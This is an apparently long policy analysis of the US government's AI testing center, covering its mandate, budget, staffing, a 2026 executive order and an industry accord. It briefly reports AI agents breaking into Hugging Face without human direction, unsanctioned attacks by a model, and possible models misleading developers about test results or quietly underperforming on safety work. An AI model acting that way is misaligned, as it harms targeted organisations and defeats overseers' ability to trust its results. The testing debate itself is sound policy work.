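Propensities are harder to measure than hacking skill, which is a reason to choose propensity tests carefully but doesn't justify leaving the subject out. An office that tests fewer things can test them properly, and hacking and weapons suit a measurement agency. A hacking challenge has a clear outcome, because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't, while people disagree much more about what counts as an unfair or deceptive answer. But the center already measures contested things, such as whether a Chinese model's answers agree with Communist Party narratives. The UK institute's 29.2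 percent is also a measurement, with uncertainties that the institute could state.

Expertise is a better argument for narrowing the mandate. The center can call on people with security clearances who know which answers about a weapon are dangerous, and no university or private tester can easily replace them. There is no classified body of knowledge about discrimination, or about why a model deceives people. But the center also has early access to models, which would help a researcher who studies deception as much as one who studies nerve agents. The center can also widen access without giving up secrecy. In March 2026 it began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

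The focus on security has also kept the center's support in both parties, which it needs because no statute protects it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the 2025 mandate as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as going "hand in hand", according to MacKenzie. If Lutnick had kept the tests for discrimination, the center might well have lost the administration's support, given what the Action Plan calls for removing from NIST's risk framework. The political argument for dropping loss-of-control tests is much weaker. Trump himself signed an accord that mentions alignment and unintended hacking, so an official who proposed testing for them could hardly be accused of reviving Biden's agenda.

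The main objection to a narrow mandate is that AI can cause harm without a human adversary. Carvao complained in 2025 that the government was turning away from reducing long-term risk. A year later, the concern was more concrete, because agents had attacked Hugging Face with no human directing them. Such an attack does the same damage as one directed by a person, but a tester who thinks only about attackers will look for ways a person might misuse the model and may never test what it does when left alone with a hard task.

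The present text is flexible enough to cover hacking by AI agents. An agent that breaks into a company is a cybersecurity risk no matter who started it, and after July nobody can call that risk undemonstrated. The October practices suggest that the center's leaders read the mandate this way. The text fits less well when a model misleads its developer about its test results or quietly does poor work on safety research, since neither involves breaking into anything. Relying on that flexibility also leaves the decision to the director, who might drop the subject simply because the staff were busy with tests that the mandate names.

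The other objection is that no federal body with early access to models tests for social harms anymore. This loss is smaller than it looks in the table. Biden's memorandum called for testing civil rights risks only where appropriate, and neither of the two detailed evaluations AISI published in 2024 included such a test. Much of the harm also depends on how a business uses a model. A bank that screens loan applications with AI must follow the laws against discrimination in lending, and regulators can examine its decisions without testing the model.

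But regulators usually act after applicants have been turned down, and they would have to examine thousands of businesses that may all rely on the same few models. Some of this harm would be easy to detect earlier. A tester could have a model rate many pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the ratings. The test requires no security clearance and little computing power, so a university could run it on any public model. But a university could not run it before release, when the developer can still fix the problem before anyone is turned down because of it.

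## How much money and staff does the center have, and how much does testing need?

The center has received $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, about 0.5 percent of NIST's current budget. That is probably enough for 20 to 30 people and a modest amount of computing. House appropriators have proposed up to $15 million for fiscal 2027. Representative Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to make the center permanent, thinks it needs about $100 million a year, though he says nobody can yet know the exact figure.

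### Three years at $10 million

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the center's funding at $10 million a year for fiscal 2024 through 2026. Fiscal 2024 began on October 1, 2023, a month before the Commerce Department founded AISI. For fiscal 2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, which generally carries over the previous year's amounts. Meanwhile, the center's workload grew. It had agreements with two developers in 2024 and five by May 2026, and it had also begun evaluating Chinese models.

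For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut NIST's total budget by $325 million, MeriTalk reported. The plan would have taken $150 million from research and standards work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Congress refused and gave NIST $1.85 billion, up from $1.16 billion, MacKenzie reported in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. About $386 million of the new total was for construction.

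House and Senate negotiators directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for the center. NIST could therefore give the center less than $10 million and still follow the instruction. The instruction appears in the joint explanatory statement, which tells agencies how to divide their money, and Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the passage.

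Under the 2026 deal, an agency needs congressional approval to eliminate a program or cut more than 5 percent of its staff or funding, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. That makes the center harder to close quietly than its lack of a founding statute suggests. But the protection comes from a yearly spending law, and the words "up to" leave it arguable whether spending less on the center counts as a cut.

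### The bills for fiscal 2027

In a report prepared for its May 2026 vote, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered the center up to $15 million. The committee told NIST to use part of this money for grants to other organizations for work on AI chip security and ways to verify a chip's location. The report does not set the size of the grant program. If NIST spent $5 million on it, the center would have no more for its own work than it has now.

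The committee also gave NIST two new AI assignments, each due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. NIST would have to produce a security framework covering the supply chain, validation and monitoring of AI systems, and guidance on the risks of open-source models. Some of this work would probably fall to the center. The committee set aside no separate money for either assignment, though the same report provides up to $8 million for training first responders to fly drones.

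NIST's total budget would fall by 30 percent, to $1.3 billion. More than half of the cut would come from construction, but the account that funds NIST's laboratories would lose a fifth of its money. Of the remaining $1 billion in that account, House Appropriations Committee Democrats counted $725 million for research outside "community projects", which are grants that members of Congress request for particular organizations. The center works with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on standards and guidance, so a larger budget for the center could achieve less if that laboratory has to lay off staff.

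The current House figures are a poor guide to what NIST will get. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The previous year's bill also lacked bipartisan support at that stage, but the final compromise passed the House 397 to 28 and gave NIST over $500 million more than the House subcommittee had first proposed.

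On November 12, six weeks into the new fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bills. The opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields of research the bill supports at NIST and two other agencies, but gives no figure for the center. Both chambers have to pass the same text before any of the new money is available.

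### Staff and pay

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* calls the center "tiny" and reports that people have left, but doesn't say how many. The center has also lacked a permanent director for months. Even a few departures matter in an office this small. If the center has 20 people, the reported plan to move three of its officials to the White House would remove 15 percent of its staff.

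At a House hearing on July 22, 2026, Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whether the center had enough resources. Kratsios answered that it "can certainly benefit from more". He said hiring is difficult because people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. He prefers to recruit skilled people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government.

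Kratsios endorsed testing more warmly in this statement than he had earlier in the year, when he stressed standards. But he named no sum and was not presenting a budget request. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he said at the same hearing that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. His statement is good evidence that hiring is a problem, but it gives little reason to expect the White House to ask for more money.

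Tours of duty bring in people who know how current models work, but short stays mean that more of their time goes to training. If a new tester needs six months to learn the center's methods and leaves after two years, a quarter of that person's time goes to learning the job, and an office that employs 20 such people gets the work of about 15. For someone who stays four years, the share spent learning falls to an eighth.

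### How much bigger is the British institute?

Published comparisons of the center with the UK institute differ. The Associated Press put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, claimed in February 2026 that the UK institute "has 10x more staff and 10x more funding", which would make the British budget about $100 million. The statement is one of the endorsements in the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection supporting a bill that would authorize the center.

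As written, SIIA's sentence compares the UK institute with NIST, but NIST's budget is $1.85 billion, so the comparison makes sense only if SIIA meant the center. SIIA gives no source for either ratio, and it had a reason to choose a large round number because it was arguing for more funding.

Exchange rates probably don't explain the gap between the two figures. If the British budget had stayed the same in pounds, the pound would have had to lose a fifth of its value against the dollar between February and the autumn. More likely, SIIA rounded up, or the two sources counted different things, such as computing or research grants. The Associated Press' budget figure is the better one to use because it comes from a news organization with no stake in the bill, although it too lacks a breakdown.

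If the UK institute has ten times the center's staff and eight times its money, the center spends about 25 percent more per person. That would not be surprising, because technical salaries are generally higher in the United States. But the calculation depends on SIIA's staff ratio, and neither SIIA nor the Associated Press gives a headcount for either body.

The budgets also pay for different work. The UK institute studies how persuasive chatbots are and how people use them for emotional support, which are not among the center's tasks. Much of the American expertise on weapons and hacking is in the Energy Department and the NSA, which have their own budgets. Total federal spending on testing is therefore higher than $10 million, and the gap between the two countries is smaller than eight to one. The gap is still wide for the work the two bodies share, such as running hacking tests on new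 models before release.

### What $10 million buys

The appropriations texts don't divide the $10 million among salaries, computing and buildings. Every amount in the illustrative budget below is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people at $300,000 each | $6.0 million |
| Computing | Paid for at commercial prices | $2.5 million |
| Secure facilities | One small classified workspace with its own computers | $1.0 million |
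| Outside help | Contracts for experts and new tests | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $10.0 million |

The $300,000 per person consists of a $180,000 salary, $63,000 in benefits (35 percent of salary) and $57,000 for office space, equipment, travel and administration.

If half of the 20 people test models while the others write guidance, work on standards, deal with companies and run the office, the center has ten testers. It has averaged about two evaluations a month, so the testers can give each one five person-months, for example five people for a month. That is workable for a check of one subject but thin for an evaluation that covers hacking, biology, chemistry and safeguards, particularly when the developer grants access only shortly before launch.

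Raising pay would shrink the staff. If the average salary were $400,000, with benefits still at 35 percent and other costs unchanged, each person would cost $597,000. The same $6 million would then pay for ten people. The center would probably do better to pay a few specialists much more and keep the rest on ordinary federal salaries, if its hiring rules allow that.

For classified testing, staff need clearances, an approved room and computers cut off from ordinary networks. Borrowing a workspace from the NSA or the Energy Department would save the center $1 million, enough to pay for three more people, but the center would have to wait its turn to use the room.

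The budget limits the science most directly through computing. Split across 24 evaluations, $2.5 million comes to about $104,000 each. Successful GPT-6 Astra runs on the UK institute's Zero Energy network cost a median of $429, so $104,000 pays for about 240 runs at that price. That is plenty for measuring whether a model can break into one or two networks.

The year's computing budget is far too small to measure rare misbehavior. At the same price per run, the 3,000 or so clean runs needed to rule out a violation rate of one in 1,000 would cost nearly $1.3 million, or half that budget, for one model and one kind of misconduct. At $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test, they would cost about $500,000. Breaking into a hardened network is a long task. Shorter tasks would cost less but might give a model less opportunity to misbehave.

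Developers can reduce these costs by donating computing, as Anthropic has promised to do. The center can't expect donations from Chinese developers whose models it tests without an agreement, so it has to find its own computing for those tests. With enough computing of its own, the center could also decide for itself when to run another thousand tests on an American model.

### Is $100 million the right figure?

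Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators in April to raise funding above the 2026 level but named no amount. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year. When the House science committee considered the bill in June, he called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He argued that the bill gives the center too many responsibilities for $20 million.

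Obernolte then withdrew the amendment, saying no one could yet know exactly how much the center needs. He expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. Committee chairman Brian Babin also favored more than $20 million but worried that the wrong figure could hurt the bill's chances. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. At the July hearing, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte repeated that the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year".

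His figure is therefore based on a judgment about workload, and neither Roll Call nor FedScoop reports a cost breakdown for it. It is close to what the UK institute reportedly receives, so it is plausible for a national testing body, but the American center may not need the same amount.

Divided in the same proportions as the illustrative budget, $100 million would pay for 200 people and $25 million of computing. If the center kept doing 24 evaluations a year and half its staff tested models, each evaluation would get 50 person-months, far more than most would need. So $100 million would be justified only if the center took on different work, such as testing models repeatedly as developers update them, keeping specialist teams for each type of risk, and measuring how often models misbehave unprompted. The $25 million for computing would cover about 19 of the 3,000-run tests at the higher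 price.

The center could not use $100 million at once. Growing from 20 people to 200 would mean hiring 180 testers and other specialists, and companies pay them more, as Kratsios said. Many of them would also need security clearances before they could do the classified work. With $20 million, the center could double its staff and its computing, and its managers would learn how quickly they can hire. The budget figures support that first increase much more firmly than the full $100 million.

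## Who has controlled federal testing since the executive order of June 2026?

Since June 2026, control over the testing of American frontier models has shifted from the Commerce Department toward the NSA and the White House. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 put the NSA's director in charge of deciding how good at hacking a model must be before it needs a special review, and left NIST with a consulting role. CAISI still tests models, but it lost two directors between April and July and appears to have published no model assessments since then. Two unnamed former officials say its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office.

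### The review process, step by step

Trump signed the order on June 2. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. In April, Anthropic had announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners first so they could strengthen their defenses before a tool so good at finding software flaws became widely available. The order makes a similar staged release federal policy.

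Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the treasury, defense and homeland security secretaries 60 days, until August 1, to build the process. The defense secretary was to act through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary through CISA's director. The three secretaries had to consult the White House chief of staff (through National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (acting through NIST's director).

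| Step | Who acts | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified cyber benchmark | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | NSA director | Not among the officials the director must consult |
| Design a voluntary framework for reviews | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | Consulted |
| Examine a covered model early | "The Federal Government" | Not specified |
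| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and "the Federal Government" | Not specified |

The secret benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that passes a certain threshold becomes a covered frontier model. Biden's revoked order based its threshold on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer could calculate in advance. Test results are a better measure of the danger, because a small, efficient model may be good at hacking. But a developer can't know whether its model is covered until someone tests it.

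The wording leaves some doubt about who applies the threshold to a particular model. The officials must "determine the threshold", and the NSA's director makes "such a determination". Read literally, that phrase covers setting the threshold but not applying it. Trump gave nobody else the job of applying it, so the NSA most likely does both.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

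The 30 days therefore count back from the release to partners, not from the public launch. If a developer planned to give partners access on October 1 and the public access on November 1, government testers could start on September 1. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that let the testers in on September 29 would also comply with the order.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute, and that the order invokes none. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that although Trump used this clause to rule out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI, a government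 benchmark for dangerous capability is what a mandatory system would need.

### Where this leaves NIST and the center

In the order, Trump mentions NIST once, in section 3, and never mentions the center. Three days after signing it, he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI for national security. In the memorandum, he told the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this work could include joint testing. He does not mention the center in the memorandum's section on AI threats either.

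Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 statement made the center industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, and Trump did not cancel it. A company with a new model can therefore go to the government through either its agreement with the center or the new framework. Some administration officials complained that the order had assigned the center's existing work to a new group, according to unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

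The overlap is partial because the new benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks remain with the center.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the order also relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organizations should do technical work such as the benchmarking, and with what resources. The NSA can presumably absorb the cost of new tests more easily than the center can.

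### A finished framework that the public can't read

On August 3, a White House official said that the administration had finalized the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to brief companies the next day. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or when reviews would begin.

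The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House kept the framework private even though it is unclassified. An official told Axios that unclassified documents don't automatically become public, according to tportal's Croatian article *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The official criteria and test methods would go only to developers and researchers who needed them.

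Reports differ on how much of the framework the companies had seen. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. But on the day of the briefing, unnamed people told Semafor that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the framework's details. Both accounts can be true if the companies had read a draft but not the final version. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also raised the problem that anyone not at the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in to a process they couldn't read about.

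This problem is worst for developers who publish their models' weights. A review is useful to them only before release, so they would need to know the rules early. Yet *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had mostly left open-source developers out of its preview. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published.

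As of September 10, the White House had not published the framework or indicated when it would. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* also reported that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, wrote to the White House to ask for the framework.

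A month later, the basic questions about the framework were still open. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 13 article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether companies in the program may still share models with foreign governments. As of early December, there was no known later release of the framework.

### How voluntary is it?

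In June, while officials were still designing the framework, the government intervened in two releases. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

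That same day, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really created an involuntary system of advance approval. The progressive Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter had described a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House shapes the industry case by case without clear rules.

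"Licensing" overstates what the order did. The restrictions on Fable 5 were export controls, a separate power, and neither intervention depended on the section 3 process, which did not yet exist. But the critics are right that any developer who watched what happened to Fable 5 has a strong reason to volunteer its next model for review.

The White House has also tried to influence who else gets to test. In September, Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to a Greek account, Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Politico's sources were an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter and an unnamed senior US official. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models.

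Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, adding that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Accounts of the reason come only from the unnamed sources and from Anthropic's statement that it was coordinating wider access with the US government. The lack of access could be a considerable loss to the public, because the UK institute has been the main public source of findings like those on Astra's unsanctioned attacks.

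### Two directors and an acting head

In April, a former Anthropic researcher became the center's director. Within days the White House asked him to resign, according to the Wall Street Journal article, and some unnamed officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* calls this a firing, but also reports that he was gone almost immediately.

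Chris Fall replaced him as director of the government's main office for testing models and resigned after about three months. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the department confirmed the resignation on July 20. The confirmation came four days after Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems and one day before OpenAI said the agents were its own.

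Since then Arvind Raman, NIST's director, has been the center's acting director while running the rest of NIST. An acting head can sign documents and keep the work going, but it's harder for him to argue with the White House every week about what the center may publish, or to recruit specialists who want to know who their boss will be next year.

### What happened to the published reports?

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. White House officials had also told the center to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Both claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The center continued to evaluate models internally. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not confirm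 the instruction, but said that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

If there was such an order, the center did not stop at once. Its reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Officials may have made an exception for foreign models or approved each report separately. None of the news accounts includes an explanation.

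The center appears to have published no model assessments or other results of its own tests since the Kimi K3 report. According to the Associated Press, Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped, though the article doesn't name the members or describe any reply. In November the AP wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because the center still publishes advice on how to test. The October practices on AI incidents and NIST's November draft on uplift both came out after the last model report.

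Members of Congress may have trouble learning why. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Lutnick on October 16 that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026) is about the Commerce Department in general and does not mention the center.

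The center's scientists could be more affected by another change at the department, which in August removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026). A tester could have cited those bans if superiors wanted a finding softened. Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was mainly worried about census data, but he also listed NIST among the bodies whose work must stay free of political interference.

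### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the center had recently been "asked to informally report to an office of the White House". Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the conversations and wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The article doesn't say which office, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. The account fits October reports of a plan to move three of the center's officials to the White House, but no document has confirmed it.

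The word "informally" suggests that the official chain of command, from the center through NIST to the commerce secretary, has not changed. That makes the arrangement hard to oversee. A committee that wants to know why the center dropped a test can summon the NIST director, who may not have made the decision. White House advisers often decline to testify to Congress, and there may be no written instruction for the committee to request.

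The center has no legal independence, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Lutnick showed this when he rewrote its tasks in 2025. Before June, the center had some independence in practice because the president's advisers had little interest in a small measurement office, but they have been very interested since Mythos and Fable 5.

### The accord of September 29

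Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It fills a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
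2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports of both.

The government has no part in any of the four. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies will instead meet among themselves to establish standards and best practices. They could have done this work with NIST, since helping industry write voluntary standards is one of the center's official tasks.

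The accord and the center's agreements also cover different sets of companies. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are in both. Microsoft has an agreement with the center but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no announced testing agreements with the center.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signers agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

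Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing plays if companies are building their own evaluation systems and hiring outsiders. One answer is that federal testers report to officials who have to defend networks, whether or not the company likes it. An auditor reports to the board of the company that paid for the audit, and that company can limit the auditor's access or end the contract. But this answer holds only if federal testers have access as good as the auditor's.

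### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is made up of senior officials, is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and adopted its charter on October 15. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department.

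Two of the task force's assignments directly concern testing. Clayton and Cairncross lead a working group on carrying out the accord, and Michael is to develop ways for companies to warn the government about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to a White House summary quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. At present, the government may learn of an incident like the one at Hugging Face from the victim. Under its charter, the task force will reportedly also consider whether the law should require companies to give such warnings.

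The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Counting from the first meeting, the report is due around February 12, 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that no act of Congress backs the plan. The White House could dissolve the Force as easily as it created it, and established it for only those 120 days.

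Kupor has talked about testing more concretely than his colleagues. He said on October 12 that the Force was considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He imagined that outside auditors would report to company boards, and that officials could check compliance and take enforcement action. The center already has the tools and agreements to check such claims, and hiring a second team would be slow.

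### Does security control make testing better?

The strongest argument for giving the NSA a leading role is its skill. The agency breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so its staff know which of a model's hacking techniques would work against a real target. They can also keep the test tasks secret. A civilian office that relies on public hacking contests can't match this.

But the center could already draw on that skill, as it did when it tested o1. Getting better cyber tests is a reason to have the NSA write and run them, but it doesn't justify leaving NIST, which specializes in measurement, off the list of officials to consult about the threshold.

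Some people quoted by the Associated Press think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, since the center tested Fable 5's safeguards before the government lifted the controls in June. There is less evidence that the center would get more money, because House appropriators, not the White House, proposed the increase for 2027.

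The more common complaint is about secrecy, but the benchmark's tasks, the threshold and the review procedure deserve different treatment. The tasks in a classified benchmark have to stay secret or the test stops working. Whether to disclose the threshold is harder to decide, because a developer who knew it might tune a model to score just below it, but a developer also needs some idea of where it lies to plan a launch. The rules on who may apply, how long a review takes, how a developer can contest the outcome and whether it may publish the result are not military secrets, and the White House doesn't classify them. Companies may speak more freely if their own information stays confidential, but the order already provides for that.

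Critics also worry that political pressure could lead officials to alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. The existing evidence is about who leads the center and which reports are published, and it suggests that political pressure could also work against a company. Anthropic has been in a feud with the administration, the first director to be removed had worked there, and the government placed export controls on its newest models. Those controls may have been justified, but a published test would have let outsiders judge.

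One agency probably sets the threshold, runs the test and announces the result. Suppose a model is covered if it succeeds in more than 10 of 20 simulated attacks, and its true success rate is exactly 50 percent. It will pass the threshold about 41 percent of the time, and two rounds of testing will disagree about 48 percent of the time. A tester who prefers one answer can therefore repeat the test until that answer appears. This would be a routine measurement problem if a different office had fixed the number of runs beforehand or could repeat the test. When the same people control every step in secret, nobody outside can tell whether they reran a borderline test to get the result they wanted.

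The NSA also has its own interest in early access, because it uses software flaws for espionage. A model unusually good at finding them would be valuable to its hackers in the weeks before anyone else has it. Trump anticipated such use, because the order makes access subject to "appropriate" limits on use. Those limits are supposed to be in the framework, which the public can't read, though the companies that attended the briefing may have.

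## Who campaigned to keep the center, and with what arguments?

Companies, trade associations, universities and nonprofits have campaigned for the center since 2024. They asked Congress to write it into law, but Congress hasn't. After Trump returned to the White House, they mostly stopped talking about safety and defended the center's work as a way for the United States to lead in AI. The campaign was probably only a small part of why the center survived, because AI companies and the new administration each had their own uses for a federal tester.

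### The coalition

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has campaigned most visibly to keep the center. It led or co-led letters in July 2024, October 2024, March 2025 and April 2026. Its partner in 2024 was the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) joined them that October and headed the list of signers on another letter the next spring.

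The Federation of American Scientists, a policy nonprofit, signed both 2024 letters. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, signed neither but argued in its own papers for keeping the center.

Among developers, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon signed the July 2024 letter. Anthropic and Google joined them on the October letter, after OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute test their models. Elon Musk's xAI signed neither letter.

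About 50 organizations signed the first letter and more than 60 signed the second. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* described the second group as ranging from "tech industry giants to leaders in the movement for AI safeguards." There were fewer independent supporters than signatories, since trade associations signed alongside their member companies.

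The campaign's documents contain little information about who funds it. Trade associations get most of their money from members' dues. IAPS says it accepts no money that could compromise its research, but its White House submission doesn't list its donors. ARI's letters don't list its donors either.

### The letters of 2024

In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation and ITI (2024) asked the Senate and House committees that oversee NIST to authorize the institute. They argued mainly that voluntary standards would lead more businesses to buy AI. They said many businesses were holding back because they feared AI's risks, and most of these couldn't design their own tests, so standards would reassure them. The letter quoted the institute's own version of this reasoning: "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation."

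The letter also cited praise from members of the institute's research consortium. One of the two members it quoted was ITI, the letter's co-leader.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and ITI (2024) wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress on October 21, two weeks before the presidential election. They wanted a law before the end of the year, with money for an institute that would do research and test models before release. They argued that other countries were founding their own institutes and that without one the United States would "risk letting other countries write the rules for this powerful technology." The letter doesn't mention the election, although Trump had promised to revoke the executive order that led to the institute.

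Competition was therefore part of the case from the start, but in 2024 the signers presented safety as the institute's purpose and the source of its commercial value. Congress did not act by the deadline.

### A change of vocabulary

Some advocates began courting the new administration before it had made any decision about the institute. In early February 2025, a group of technology nonprofits backed Howard Lutnick's nomination as commerce secretary, partly because he supported standard-setting at NIST, according to Axios (2025).

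Two weeks later, when news of NIST's planned layoffs broke, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the institute would be "gutted." Fortune (2025) wrote that it seemed "effectively done for." ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the cuts "a gift to China" (MacKenzie, *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff*).

On March 10, SIIA, ARI and six other groups sent Lutnick a letter, *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025). It never names the institute or uses the word "safety." The signers defended NIST's AI work as a whole, traced it to Trump's first term and praised its "light-touch, non-regulatory approach." They also conceded "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach." ITI did not sign this letter, but it joined a separate appeal to Lutnick in support of NIST's cybersecurity work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarized that appeal.

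Four days earlier, ARI had gathered start-up founders and investors for another letter. That letter (AI Innovators Alliance, 2025) did name the institute, and listed safety among the subjects that need American standards. It mainly argued that the government needed to know what frontier models can do and how close developers are to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), and that finding out was the institute's job.

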